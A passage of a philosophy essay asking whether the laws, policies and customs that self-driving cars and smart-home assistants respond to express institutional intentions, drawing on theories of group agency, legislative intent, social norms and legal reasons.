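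Margaret Gilbert thinks that account leaves something out. If two people are walking together and one wanders off without a word, the other is entitled to complain, even if neither made a promise. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which the two create by showing that they are ready to act as one body. Neither can cancel it alone, and each has commitments of their own that derive from it. On her view, a group may intend something that no member still personally wants. For example, the staff of a traffic authority could be jointly committed to keeping a stop sign that they all privately think is pointless. Gilbert's theory is therefore closer than Bratman's to the institutional reading, although it requires no separate group mind.

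Kirk Ludwig is more thoroughly individualist. The sentence "we moved the cars" can mean that each of us moved one, or that all of us moved them together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, which cites Ludwig, even the collective meaning requires only one event with several agents, and no agent above the individuals. If sentences about institutions work similarly, "the company delayed the launch" is shorthand for what people did in their roles at the company.

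Seumas Miller reaches a similar conclusion without collective intentions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, he explains joint action in terms of collective ends, which are not intentions. Each participant has the end, for example getting the child out of the water, and they pursue it together. His *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025) connects meaningful human control with collective moral responsibility and the design of institutions. An individualist can therefore take institutions seriously and still deny that they are agents in their own right.

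Individualists have a good answer to the discursive dilemma. The dilemma shows that a group's decision can differ from what most members wanted, but this also happens in elections, and the losers can accept the result without supposing that some further mind decided it. C voted against the safeguard but helps to fit it because he accepted the board's procedure. This explanation involves only directors, employees and the rules they follow.

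Pettit could reply that we still need the company's attitudes to predict what it will do next. Suppose the company records in its minutes that it is adding the safeguard because the risk is serious and the cost acceptable. If new tests show that the risk is trivial, a regulator who has read the minutes can expect the company to drop the safeguard, without knowing anything about A, B or C. The prediction would still hold if all three directors had since retired. An individualist can agree that the minutes are useful, and explain that this is because whoever now works there has accepted them as a guide.

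The two sides disagree less about how companies behave than about what it takes to be an agent. I think the evidence favours a modest version of premise 4, on which some institutions have stable aims and judgements that guide what their members do and can differ from what most members think, but it doesn't clearly favour anything stronger. If individualism is true, the institutional reading is wrong that such reasons belong to the institution *as such*. But an individualist can also explain the case of the retired official whose successor never removed her stop sign. The car responds to a sign that stays in force under a procedure the present staff accept, so the explanation doesn't require any one person who still wants it there. This improves the individual reading, but moves it somewhat away from the idea that a norm carries a particular policy-maker's intention.

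### Companies and states

A typical company comfortably meets List and Pettit's conditions. It has aims, such as making a profit, and it gathers information and changes its plans when a product fails. It can also make commitments through an authorised voice. Pettit stresses that this is possible because what the voice says determines the group's attitudes. A carmaker that signs a contract for a thousand cameras cannot easily excuse itself by saying it misread its own intentions.

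Large companies are less unified than this suggests. The safety division may treat a junction as dangerous while the marketing division advertises the car as suitable for it. People also have conflicting beliefs, and such a company is still an agent if it has some way to notice and settle the conflict. If no office has that task, it may be more accurate to attribute reasons to the divisions than to the company.

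Companies are therefore the clearest case of institutions with reasons, but this adds very little to the argument about traffic norms, because companies generally do not make traffic law. A manufacturer's reasons matter mainly when it writes its own policy, such as how much room the car must leave when passing a cyclist.

States make the rules, and Pettit counts them as group agents. They have constitutions, courts and treaties, and they pursue aims even as their personnel change. But a state is much more divided than a company. A transport ministry may want traffic to move faster while a city council puts a stop sign on a busy road. Pettit's framework allows for this, since a group can hand particular issues to smaller bodies and keep only background oversight. The council's decision can then count as the state's decision if some higher authority could overrule it. Without such oversight,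 it would be better to treat the council as an agent in its own right.

It is also unclear who the members of a state are. Its officials clearly play their parts intentionally, but most citizens obey traffic law without much thought for the state. Many citizens never chose to live under it, but this does not rule them out as members, because Pettit does not require membership to be voluntary. A defender could say that only officials are members and that the state makes rules for everyone else, much as a company sets prices for its customers. This is enough for premise 4, but the state's reasons would then be those of an organisation of officials and not of the whole population.

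A traffic authority does well on this test if it reviews its signs. If it would remove the stop sign after the council rebuilt the junction as a roundabout, or add a traffic light if crashes continued, then it pursues an aim as circumstances change, and the sign expresses a reason that outlasts the official who ordered it. But if the authority never looked at the junction again, whatever happened there, the sign might still be legally binding but would be weak evidence that the authority now wants cars to stop. Whether a body that is an agent intends everything in its rules is a separate question, and an especially difficult one for legislatures.

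### Society at the junction

A society, in the ordinary sense of all the people who live together in a place, has no board, spokesperson or procedure for resolving conflicts between its views. If the council rebuilt the junction where drivers let one car in from the side road, no procedure would determine what the society wanted drivers to do next. A new custom might develop, or drivers might compete for space.

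Society does even worse on Pettit's test than the rescuers on the beach, who had a common aim and a plan they could all see. The drivers may have only their separate aims of getting through the junction and an expectation of how others will behave. Two drivers who catch each other's eye and take turns may briefly share an intention in Bratman's sense, but that intention belongs to the two of them, not to society.

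A defender of the institutional reading might compare society to a beehive. Pettit accepts that a hive can act like a single agent, pursuing goals and adapting to new conditions, although no bee directs it. He also describes how a flock of birds could find food in varied environments if each bird flew towards food it detected and stayed close to its neighbours. Customs might coordinate drivers similarly.

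Pettit assumes that human beings do not form group agents by this route, because we regard what we do for a group's purposes as our own actions, which we can in principle justify or excuse. This is more an assumption about people than an argument, and someone who relies only on the three functional conditions might reject it. Even then, the comparison with a hive doesn't show that the society of drivers is an agent. A hive reliably responds to food shortages and threats in ways that keep it going. We would need similar evidence that the society of drivers pursues some goal of its own through the custom and would change the custom when the goal required it. Better traffic flow is not such evidence, since many useful patterns arise without an agent producing them.

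Gilbert's theory makes it more plausible that a society can have reasons of its own, because a joint commitment needs no formal procedure. Drivers glare at someone who refuses to let a car in, and they seem to think they are entitled to. Gilbert would say that the offender has broken a joint commitment. In her work on political obligation, she also applies joint commitment to whole countries, so large numbers are not an obstacle in principle. But drivers will also glare at a visitor who has never been to the town and has not shown any readiness to take part in a local commitment. The glare may therefore show only that the regular drivers expect cooperation and resent its absence. Even if the regular drivers do have a joint commitment, the group with the rule is those drivers, not society as a whole.

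Organisation comes in degrees, so it is hard to draw an exact line between crowds and corporations. Critics of French made this point against his sharp division between the two. If residents near the junction formed an association, wrote down the custom and met each year to review it, the association would be a small group agent with a traffic policy. The policy would be one of the association's reasons, but drivers elsewhere who follow the same custom would still have no such association.

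"Society" can also mean people organised politically. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to use the word this way when they describe traffic rules as something that society defines through the public authority. In this sense, society acts through the state and has reasons if the state does. This makes sense of the phrase "the society as a whole" for traffic law, but not for the unwritten conventions that they also want a car to respect, because no public authority defined those.

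If society is not an agent, the institutional reading covers laws, regulations and the policies of organisations, but leaves out most social norms. This is a practical problem for designers who use the proximity scale, because they can name a traffic authority for the stop sign, but for the custom at the side road they can name only the drivers who follow it. Those drivers' expectations may well be good reasons for the car to yield, but they are the reasons of many individuals. To count both norms, a theory would have to use the institutional reading for the sign and the individual reading for the custom, or the individual reading for both.

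## Does a norm express the intention of the body behind it?

An institution can be an agent without intending everything in its rules. A rule may stay in a company's handbook only because nobody has deleted it, and a state may enforce a law that no current official has read. Premise 3, that norms express the intentions of institutions or their members, therefore needs a separate argument.

Lawyers have long argued about whether a statute expresses the legislature's intention, because judges often look for that intention when a statute is unclear. A statute looks like a favourable case for the premise that norms express the intention of the body behind them since, unlike the custom of letting one car in from the side road, it has a known author, a date and an official text.

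### "They" or "it"

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called a 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. The New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* summarises the sceptical argument behind that phrase, which is that each legislator has intentions but there is no clear way to add them together, so there is no legislative intent. Some judges agree. *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (Tan, 2024) quotes a majority of the High Court of Australia, who described a collective mental state behind a statute as a fiction that serves no useful purpose.

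People who disagree about almost everything else in legal interpretation share this doubt. Manning (2015) writes in *Inside Congress's Mind* that legal realists, pragmatists, textualists and followers of Ronald Dworkin all start from the view that a large, complex body has no subjective intention about the difficult questions that usually reach a court. This view is limited to difficult questions, so a sceptic can still accept that a legislature that votes for stop signs wants cars to stop at them in ordinary traffic.

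The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has a different reason for doubting that we should look behind the text. Members of a modern legislature come from very different backgrounds and cannot rely on unspoken understandings, so they need a fixed text to argue about and vote on. Waldron thinks only that text has authority. In a passage that Tan quotes, he adds that citizens owe respect to the legislature and its procedures, not to the majority as such. If he is right, even a purpose shared by every member of the majority would not be part of the law.

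### Sixty votes for a duty to stop

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a tired driver, John, whose car pulls over at the scene of a crash although he wants to go home. They explain that the car gives priority to the victims' interest in being rescued, and mention legal duties of rescue as a possible source of this priority. Tracing the priority to such a duty assumes that we know what the duty is for.

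Suppose a legislature of 100 members votes 60 to 40 for a law requiring drivers who come upon a road accident to stop. Of the 60 supporters, 25 want injured people to get help, 20 want witnesses to stay for the police, and 15 have no view about accidents but are trading their votes for a new harbour. A self-driving car then comes upon a crash where an ambulance crew is already at work. The car can drive on if the law's purpose is to get injured people help, but it should stop if the purpose is to keep witnesses at the scene, because its passenger may have seen something. The text of the law makes no exception for ambulances, so it requires the car to stop.

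No purpose was shared by a majority of the members. Even together, those who cared about rescue and those who cared about witnesses numbered only 45. The bill needed all three groups to pass, so the vote traders were as necessary as the members who wanted victims rescued.

Shepsle also bases his scepticism on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements in every case. Suppose the house could also have chosen a duty that exempts accidents where help has already arrived, and that the members rank the options like this.

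| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for rescue | Stop unless help is there | Always stop | No duty |
| 20 for witnesses | Always stop | No duty | Stop unless help is there |
| 15 vote traders | Always stop | Stop unless help is there | No duty |
| 40 opponents | No duty | Stop unless help is there | Always stop |

The house prefers the strict duty to no duty by 60 to 40. It also prefers no duty to a duty with the exception by 60 to 40, because the 20 think a duty that lapses when an ambulance arrives would burden drivers without securing witnesses. But it prefers the duty with the exception to the strict duty by 65 to 35. These preferences form what social choice theorists call a cycle, so whichever option the house adopts, a majority would rather have another one.

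The 25 members who favour the exception have good reason not to propose it, because the house would accept their amendment and then reject the amended bill. The law therefore lacks the exception, even though 65 members would have preferred the law with it. Anyone who inferred from the wording that the house wanted cars to stop beside an ambulance would be wrong about most members.

One reply, which Tan takes from Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, is that cycles don't arise when legislators' preferences fit on a single scale, such as from conservative to liberal. The middle voter's preference then wins. In the example, the 20 members who want witnesses don't fit the scale because they rank the middle option last. If they preferred a limited duty to none, the cycle would disappear and the exception would beat both alternatives. But this doesn't help determine what the car should track, because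 a clear majority would then favor an exception that isn't in the statute.

*Lost in Translation*, an article on social choice and statutes, objects that the sceptics misapply Arrow's theorem. Applying such results to legislative intent assumes, among other things, that legislators are omniscient and have unlimited resources for changing the law. Real legislators do not know exactly how their colleagues rank every option and have no time to try every amendment. This is a good reason to think that legislatures can reach stable decisions, but it doesn't show what this house intended about ambulances.

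### The least a legislature can intend

Joseph Raz, whose view of rules as reasons contributed to the proximity scale, thought that a legislator who votes for a bill must at least intend its text to become law, with the meaning the text will have under the ordinary conventions of that legal system. Voting would be a strange way to make law, he thought, if legislators had no idea what law they were making. A legislator can have this minimal intention without having read every clause.

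All 60 supporters intend the bill to become law, including the vote traders, who must get it passed to keep their side of the bargain. This is so despite the cycle, and even if some members lied about their motives. If a norm expresses an intention whenever the people who enacted it meant it to be law, then premise 3 is true of nearly every statute.

However, the minimal intention includes very little about why cars should stop, and part of its content comes from outside the house. If the country's courts treat a duty as lapsing once its evident purpose has been met, the 60 members may have enacted an unwritten exception for ambulances. If the courts read statutes literally, the same votes enacted no exception. So what the house "intended" about the ambulance would depend on how judges usually read statutes.

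Some textualists, who think judges should follow the enacted words, go further than Raz and say that a legislature can intend only to enact a text. Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, argues that this view is inconsistent with using context and purpose to resolve ambiguities and correct drafting errors. Suppose a clerk's error makes the law fine any driver who "stops" at an accident instead of any driver who "fails to stop". A self-driving car that followed only the printed words would not stop at accidents. Any sensible court would correct the error, and to do so it has to suppose that the legislature meant something other than what the clerk wrote. Raz's view can allow for this, since the conventions of most legal systems include correcting obvious mistakes.

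### Counting purposes

Tan thinks that a legislature can have richer intentions and that we can find them by counting. Under a simple majority rule, the house intends whatever most of its members intend. This rule gives no answer about the ambulance, because no purpose had more than 25 supporters.

Some counting rules ignore members who have no view. Under such a rule, only the 45 supporters who had a purpose count, and they favored rescue by 25 to 20, so the car can drive on. But the "state's intention" would then be the intention of only a quarter of the house. Tan acknowledges this problem, and says that the combined view of three informed legislators would be unlikely to count if the other 200 had never thought about the bill.

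He relies more on deference. Many legislators vote as their party asks, and he argues that they therefore intend a bill to do whatever its experts intend. If the 15 vote traders defer to a minister who introduced the bill for the sake of rescue, 40 members support that purpose. If the minister had the police in mind, 35 members support the witness purpose. Each figure is a majority of those who voted for the bill, though still not of the house. The result then depends on one minister's aim, and it is doubtful whether members who care only about a harbour are deferring to anyone about accidents.

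A case from the Australian Senate gives better evidence of a shared intention. A senator proposed an amendment to make clear that a section of the Migration Act did not permit acts that were otherwise illegal. A senior government senator answered that the amendment was unnecessary, because no law could permit such acts. The opposition accepted his assurance and the amendment failed. Tan infers that the Senate did not intend the section to give anyone immunity, and this seems right. If someone had asked about ambulances during the debate on the duty to stop, and both parties had accepted the minister's answer, a designer would have good evidence of what the house intended. But a debate gives this kind of evidence only on questions that someone raised.

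Counting intentions also requires deciding which ones to count. The vote traders wanted a harbour, but promoting harbours is not a reason for a car to stop at accidents. Tan accepts that such motives are real but says the purposes of parliaments and courts make them irrelevant to interpretation. Dworkin had objected that any such test relies on controversial political theory, and Tan allows that he may be right. An engineer who programs a car to follow "the purpose of the law" would have to make the same political judgement, probably without noticing.

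On the simplest version of this account, "parliament intends" means only that many legislators took part in passing a law and wanted it to have a certain effect. A statute then expresses the intentions of particular people, as the individual reading requires.

### A single plan

Richard Ekins, a legal scholar, thinks that adding up its members' intentions is the wrong way to find what a legislature intends. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, he distinguishes a group's standing intention from its particular intentions. A standing intention is a general plan for choosing particular plans, and every member must share it. A legislature's standing intention is to deliberate on reasoned proposals and to change the law when needed. Members need not share the particular intention behind each bill, so even the 40 opponents of the duty to stop can belong to a group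 that intended it.

The particular intention comes from what Ekins calls an open proposal. In *Legislative Intent and Agency*, Collins and Tan quote his definition of this as the meaning that a reasonable sole legislator who attended to the context would be likely to intend. This rules out the harbour, because no reasonable legislator would read a road safety bill as a plan for one. A legislator who had heard speeches about both victims and witnesses might well conclude that the law served both purposes. The car should then stop beside the ambulance, since the police may still need the car's passenger as a witness. This is a sensible answer, although no member of the house had both purposes in mind.

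Collins and Tan object that this imaginary legislator seems disconnected from the real legislature, and that Ekins does not adequately explain how the imaginary legislator reasons. They also doubt that all real legislators share an intention to make law for the common good. The 15 vote traders probably do not share it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature of Legislative Intent* reports that Ekins's main philosophical claim is about a "well-formed" legislature, but that he also thinks actual legislatures usually act with a definite intention that interpreters can discover. The vote traders are a bigger problem for his claim about actual legislatures than for his claim about well-formed ones.

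Their own theory treats the legislature as an agent with a "rational point of view", a set of connected commitments that persists as its members change. What the legislature intends by a statute depends on how the statute fits its other commitments. Suppose an older law already requires drivers to help the injured. The new duty to stop would add little if it only concerned rescue, which suggests that it also concerns witnesses. If many other laws release drivers from their duties once the emergency services arrive, that suggests an exception for the ambulance. An interpreter could reach either conclusion without knowing what any of the 100 members thought.

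This is the best support for the institutional reading of statutes, because it allows the legislature's intention to differ from anything its members think or know. But it relies on a fairly coherent statute book. According to Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, other statutes matter on this theory because one presumes that an agent does not contradict itself. Rival majorities may have passed those statutes decades apart, for incompatible reasons. Where lawyers have to work hard to make them consistent, it is less clear that the point of view belongs to the legislature.

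*Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* also treats the legislature as a continuing body. Later lawmakers have seen how a statute works and have had many chances to change it, so they plausibly still intend roughly what the original legislature did. The cycle in the example is a reason for caution, because members who dislike the strict duty may leave it in place for fear of having no duty at all.

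Scott Shapiro's *Legality* (2011) links law to intention in another way, using the same work by Bratman as the proximity scale. Shapiro thinks that legal systems are a means of social planning and laws are plans or planlike norms. Plans are useful because they settle what to do, so people must be able to find out what a plan requires without reopening the question it settles. If every driver had to decide whether rescue or evidence matters more before knowing whether to stop, the law would settle little. This favours following the law's text. Shapiro also allows that people can carry out a plan without sharing its aims, so the vote traders are not a problem for his view.

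Shapiro's theory explains why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could place laws on the same scale as a driver's plans. It gives less support to the claim that a law expresses what somebody intends. In his view, a plan is distinct from the state of mind of the people who adopted it, and a law can remain in force after its makers have lost interest in it. He also thinks that interpreters should have more freedom the more the legal system trusts them. A legislature could reasonably trust a judge, but not a car's software, to recognise a pointless stop.

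### What the car would be tracking

We can safely attribute only Raz's minimal intention to all 60 supporters. A car tracks that intention by following the enacted text as the courts ordinarily read it, and by changing its behaviour when the text or the reading changes. If the house adds an exception for ambulances, the car should start driving past them. If the manufacturer programmed the duty once and never updated it, the car would obey the law for now but would not track the legislature.

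Sometimes the text of a norm is all that anyone needs. Umbrello cites a European standard under which household devices may use no more than 0.5 watts in standby mode. An engineer can design a device to meet that limit without asking whether officials wanted lower bills or lower emissions. However, Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* points out that legislators sometimes pass an ambiguous statute to delegate the decision to judges and officials. If the law had said only that drivers must stop "where appropriate", tracking the legislature would largely mean tracking the courts.

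The minimal intention connects the text to people who chose to make it law and could have chosen otherwise. Talk of intention therefore adds something even if, as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1899 in a line that Solan quotes, "we ask only what the statute means". But the minimal intention doesn't support the explanation that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give for John's car. A car that responds to the victims' interest in rescue can leave once the ambulance crew has taken over, while a car that responds to the enacted duty has to stop.

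### Norms without an author

Nobody voted for the custom at the side road, so there is no minimal intention behind it. H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains how it can still be a rule. For Hart, a social rule exists when members of a group follow a pattern and also treat it as a standard, which means they criticise people who depart from it and regard the criticism as justified. If most drivers in a town buy petrol on Fridays but nobody criticises those who buy it on Mondays, the pattern is only a habit. At the side road, drivers glare at someone who refuses to let a car in, and this criticism is part of what makes the custom a rule.

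Hart thought that a legal system rests on a rule that need not have an author. Officials follow this rule when they recognise what the legislature passes as law, and the rule exists because they share the practice of doing so. A statute can therefore express the legislature's intention only because officials follow a rule that may not express anyone's intention.

Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) gives a more exact account of what people must think for a social norm to exist. Enough of them must know the rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should, perhaps with the threat of a sanction. A driver who lets one car in because of a social norm would stop doing so if she believed that nobody else did it or that nobody cared. Someone who lets cars in out of kindness, whatever others do or expect, is not following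 a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

On this account, a custom reflects only individual drivers' expectations and conditional preferences, and none of them needs to intend that the town have the custom. The connection can be weaker still if drivers are wrong about each other. Every driver at the junction might privately think the custom is silly and follow it only because she believes the others would be angry if she didn't. The norm would be real, and a car that broke it would get angry looks, but the norm would not express what anyone wants.

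Premise 3 is therefore false of some social norms if it requires an intention behind each one. It is much more plausible to claim only that social norms depend on what people expect of each other. Designers could also measure these expectations. A car could then let other drivers in where they expect it, but not in the next town, where they don't and where doing so might cause a collision.

### Whose plan is it to obey privacy law?

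Umbrello applies the theory to smart homes, where a statute, a company's policy and an unwritten custom can all cover the same camera. He begins with the case of John Baker Orange of Alabama, who bought an internet-connected camera in July 2019 from Ring, a subsidiary of Amazon. A stranger later spoke through the camera, commenting on Orange's children as they played basketball in front of the house. Orange sued, arguing that Ring had not implemented two-factor authentication (a second check at log-in, such as a text message) or required measures to encourage strong passwords. Ring said it had no evidence of an intrusion into its own systems. In December it told customers that the log-in details of 3,672 camera owners had been compromised.

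Umbrello argues that the camera brought two of Orange's distal reasons into conflict, his wish to automate his home security and his wish to keep his family safe. Both reasons belong to the user, as in the Tesla case. Umbrello mentions the law only to suggest that designers could have used state and federal rules to turn Orange's wish for security into technical requirements. The case shows how a device can fail its owner's plans, but it is not evidence that privacy law expresses what a state intends.

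Umbrello's list of reasons for a smart home assistant is more relevant to the question. The distal reasons include a "plan to adhere to privacy laws", and the proximal ones include an intention to close the security cameras for a guest. He does not say in the list whose plan this is. It is unlikely to be the legislature's, since a legislature passes a privacy law for other people to adhere to. The wording fits a company much better, and he counts compliance among a company's possible aims.

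Suppose the law requires the manufacturer to delete recordings after 30 days, and the legislature shortens the limit to seven. If the company plans to follow whatever the law is, the assistant will start deleting recordings sooner. But if the company later decides that fines are cheaper than compliance, the assistant's behaviour will change even though the law has not. The assistant tracks the legislature only as long as the company chooses to obey. Unlike the layers of software that the tracking condition allows, a company can decide to disobey.

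Suppose the homeowner, whom Umbrello calls Mary, invites a friend to dinner in a room with a camera. A data-protection statute forbids the manufacturer to share recordings without the consent of the people in them. Some legislators may have voted for it to protect privacy and others to weaken a foreign competitor, so the safest claim is again that they intended the text to be law. The manufacturer also has a data policy that forbids its staff to watch recordings. This policy is the easiest norm to attribute to an institution, because one organisation adopted it and can explain or withdraw it. But if the company copied it from a competitor, it may express little more than the company's wish to have a policy.

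The friend expects that nobody will film her at dinner, although neither she nor Mary has mentioned it. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) argues that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the context, not that it stays secret. The friend's expectation is a norm about such a flow. A norm of this kind specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it may be passed on. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, and it violates the patient's privacy if an employer finds out. At dinner, friends may see and hear each other, on the understanding that what they say stays among them. The camera adds the manufacturer as a recipient and makes a permanent record of what they say.

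Nissenbaum gives existing norms some initial weight but then asks whether a new flow of information would better serve the values and purposes of the context. A camera that let a doctor watch over a frail guest might pass this test. Her theory therefore doesn't require a norm to have an author, or even an intention behind it.

On Umbrello's list, the dinner guest matters only if someone, presumably Mary, intends to close the cameras. If Mary forgets, the assistant has no such intention to respond to. But the guest is a person, and she would object if she knew about the camera. An assistant that stopped sending recordings to the manufacturer whenever Mary had visitors would respond to the guest's own reason, and we would not have to assume that society intended anything.

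## Is a law a reason, or only a sign of what someone wanted?

A statute may well express what a legislature intended, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's argument also needs premise 5, that such an intention is the kind of reason a system must track. Veluwenkamp (2022), a philosopher at Delft, denies premise 5. He puts the word "reasons" in quotation marks when he discusses the proximity scale, because the scale consists of intentions, plans, goals, values and norms, and strictly speaking none of these is a reason. A driver who intends to steer right usually has a reason to do so, such as her exit being on the right. The reason is the position of the exit, and her intention is only her response to it.

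The difference matters to engineers because people form intentions that don't serve their goals and make plans that they have reason to abandon. An engineer told to make a car track a driver's "reasons" could build one that follows the driver's intentions and plans, or one that departs from them when the driver has reason to.

### What the addict fails to respond to

Veluwenkamp imagines Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it won't rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one, although she thinks she has. People can also be right about the facts but wrong about what those facts give them reason to do, like a driver who speeds up because someone behind her is flashing his lights. When a person makes neither mistake, the fact that counts in favour of the action is also what the person believes, so the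 two kinds of reason coincide.

Both kinds occur all along the proximity scale. An intention to brake and a plan for a whole career can each rest on a mistake.

Veluwenkamp decides which kind of reason a system must track by going back to the theories of responsibility that the tracking condition came from. These theories are meant to explain why some people lack control over what they do. A standard example is a drug addict with irresistible desires. The addict does act on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will produce one. If control only required responding to motivating reasons, she would have it. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop, such as the better life she would lead. The same is true of someone under hypnosis. The theories must therefore be about normative reasons, and Veluwenkamp concludes that the tracking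 condition must be about them too if the theories' plausibility is to support it.

This seems right about the theories, but it fits less easily with an example in the original account of meaningful human control. In that example, a commander's weapon supposedly meets the tracking condition by responding to his bad reasons for an unlawful attack. One could reply that control requires only the capacity to respond to good reasons. A murderer who could have heeded the reasons against killing was in control, and the commander had that capacity even if his weapon did not. But almost any machine with a sane user would then meet the condition, which would make it too weak to guide a designer.

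States make mistakes, as Alida does, and they can also be malicious. A law that required cars to report passengers of a certain religion might express a state's intention perfectly, but that would give a car no reason to comply. So even if institutions have intentions (premise 4) and norms express them (premise 3), it doesn't follow that a norm is worth tracking. It also no longer matters that an unwritten custom has no author. If something counts in favour of letting one car in from the side road, another car should let it in, whether or not a society intended it.

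### Two defences of wants and intentions

Kozlovski defends the loose usage that Veluwenkamp objects to. He thinks a broad term keeps the theory flexible, because different things matter in different designs. A car might follow a passenger's choice of destination but ignore her wish to cause a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. Another system might have to put norms ahead of preferences. A narrow definition could exclude something important before the designers had looked at the case.

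Kozlovski also objects directly to tracking only normative reasons. Suppose one passenger wants revenge and tells his car to run over a neighbour's flower bed, while another, a gambling addict, asks to go to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. Normative reasons count against both requests, so a car that tracked only those reasons might refuse both. Kozlovski thinks it sensible to refuse the first request but doubts that the car should refuse the second. He takes a possible remedy from Siebert and colleagues (2022), a "moral operational design domain", which is a set of explicit moral limits on what the system considers. The limits could keep cars off lawns except in emergencies and stop them from evaluating a passenger's reasons for going somewhere. He adds that normative reasons often fail to settle a choice anyway.

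Veluwenkamp could reply that the gambler's choice itself counts in favour of taking him to the casino, because adults are generally entitled to run their own lives. The vengeful passenger's choice has no such weight, because nobody is entitled to run over a neighbour's flowers. Normative reasons can therefore explain the difference between the two cases, whereas the broad usage leaves it to the designer's judgement. The explanation works less well for the college fund, since the child arguably has a claim to the money.

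The broad usage creates another problem for laws. If "reason" covers norms by definition, a car that obeys a norm is responding to a reason by definition, and premise 5 becomes too trivial to support anything. The law about religious passengers would count as a reason until somebody ruled it irrelevant, and they would need a normative reason to do that.

Internalists about reasons offer a deeper defence. They hold that what a person has normative reason to do depends on what motivates that person, a view Bernard Williams argued for in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). If this is true, facts alone never give anyone a reason, and a car that ignored people's motivations would miss part of what makes something a reason for them.

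Veluwenkamp answers in a footnote. Many people find it hard to accept that a villain has reason to reform only if he already has some motivation to be good. Some internalists, such as Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith, avoid this result by appealing to motivations that everyone would share under ideal conditions. A car would then have to track those ideal motivations, and tracking people's actual intentions would still be a mistake. Other internalists accept the result, and against them he claims only to have made explicit an assumption about reasons in the theory of meaningful human control.

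Even Williams's version does little to support premise 5. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink the mixture, even though he intends to. Likewise, a traffic authority with aims of its own may have an internal reason to lower the speed limit on a dangerous street. If a clerical error leads it to lower the limit on the wrong street, it intends the change but has no reason to make it.

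Internalism is also hard to reconcile with law. In *Legal Facts and Reasons for Action*, Gur (2019) points out that law addresses its requirements even to people who have no corresponding desire. He leaves open whether internalism could account for this by appealing to more abstract desires that a legal system helps people satisfy.

### A speed limit that outlived the roadworks

Suppose contractors are resurfacing a street with a 50 km/h limit, and they put up a temporary 30 km/h sign to protect their workers. They finish on Friday and forget to take the sign down. In this country, a posted limit is binding until someone removes the sign. On Saturday, a self-driving car turns into the street.

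If the car tracks intentions, it has two conflicting ones to follow. Whoever ordered the sign wanted slow traffic while people were working there, and that purpose no longer applies. The legislature intended posted limits to bind, and this one is still posted. For Veluwenkamp, neither intention matters in itself. The car needs to respond to whatever now counts in favour of driving at 30, so we need to know when a law gives anyone a normative reason.

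Enoch (2011), in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, thinks philosophers have made this question look more mysterious than it is. He separates legal reasons from real ones. The rules of chess give a player a chess reason not to move her king into check, but she may have no real reason not to if, for instance, she is trying to lose to a child. He suggests that having a legal reason doesn't entail having a real one, just as having an imaginary friend doesn't entail having a friend. The sign gives a legal reason for driving at 30, but whether it gives a real one depends on the circumstances. Enoch thinks it obvious that exceptionally stupid or corrupt laws may give no real reason.

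Sometimes giving a reason only means pointing one out. If you are about to insult a colleague and a friend reminds you how this would affect the atmosphere at work, she is pointing out a reason that already existed. In the same way, while the work was going on, the sign alerted drivers to a reason they could not see, the workers around the bend. If the sign is only evidence of a reason, it is misleading on Saturday, and a car with information that the work has finished can disregard it.

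Law is more than evidence, however. In *Two Logics of Authority*, Rosen (2014) distinguishes epistemic authority from a "decisionist" kind and holds that the two can affect people's practical reasoning differently. A speed limit seems to involve both. The contractors knew about hazards that drivers could not see, but no fact about the street made 30 right and 32 wrong, so somebody had to pick a number.

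Enoch's main idea is that laws trigger reasons people already have. When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, but only because they already had a reason to save money. A pedestrian who steps into the road gives a driver a reason to brake in the same way. Laws can trigger many different reasons by setting a fine, solving a coordination problem, leading others to expect compliance, or making compliance the fair thing to do because of how the law was made. He sees no need for one explanation that covers every law.

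On this view, the car should track the sign's effects. If the other drivers on Saturday afternoon are slowing to 30, a car at 50 will come up behind them dangerously fast. A parent who has seen the sign may let a child cross where she otherwise wouldn't. At three in the morning, on an empty street without a speed camera, the sign may have no effects for the car to track. And if all the other drivers ignore the sign, the existing reason to avoid collisions might favour keeping up with the traffic.

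Gur accepts much of this but doubts that the reasons were dormant. Most people could save money in countless ways before the price of milk rose, so their general reason to save was already active, and the specific reason to buy less milk was new. Similarly, he argues, the fact that a law requires something can itself be a reason when obeying it would serve a value such as coordination or fairness. That fact may be only part of a reason. If Jenny explains that she bought flowers for her grandmother, her full reason also includes that her grandmother will be happy to get them and that it is good to make one's grandmother happy.

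One could object that the reason then comes only from coordination and not from law, since a loud and charismatic passenger can also coordinate people on a sinking ship. Gur replies that law is often better at coordinating people because it is conspicuous, durable and backed by force, and because most people are disposed to obey it. His disagreement with Enoch makes little difference in the case of the car, because on both views the sign matters only where slowing down serves some purpose beyond the sign.

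### Laws as requests

A legislature's intentions might still be part of what makes a law a reason, if laws can work like requests. When a colleague asks you to read her dull draft, you acquire a reason that seems more personal than the one the grocer gave her customers. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving and explains it by the intentions of the person asking. Roughly, your colleague wants to give you a reason, lets you know this, and means the reason to depend on your recognising what she wants.

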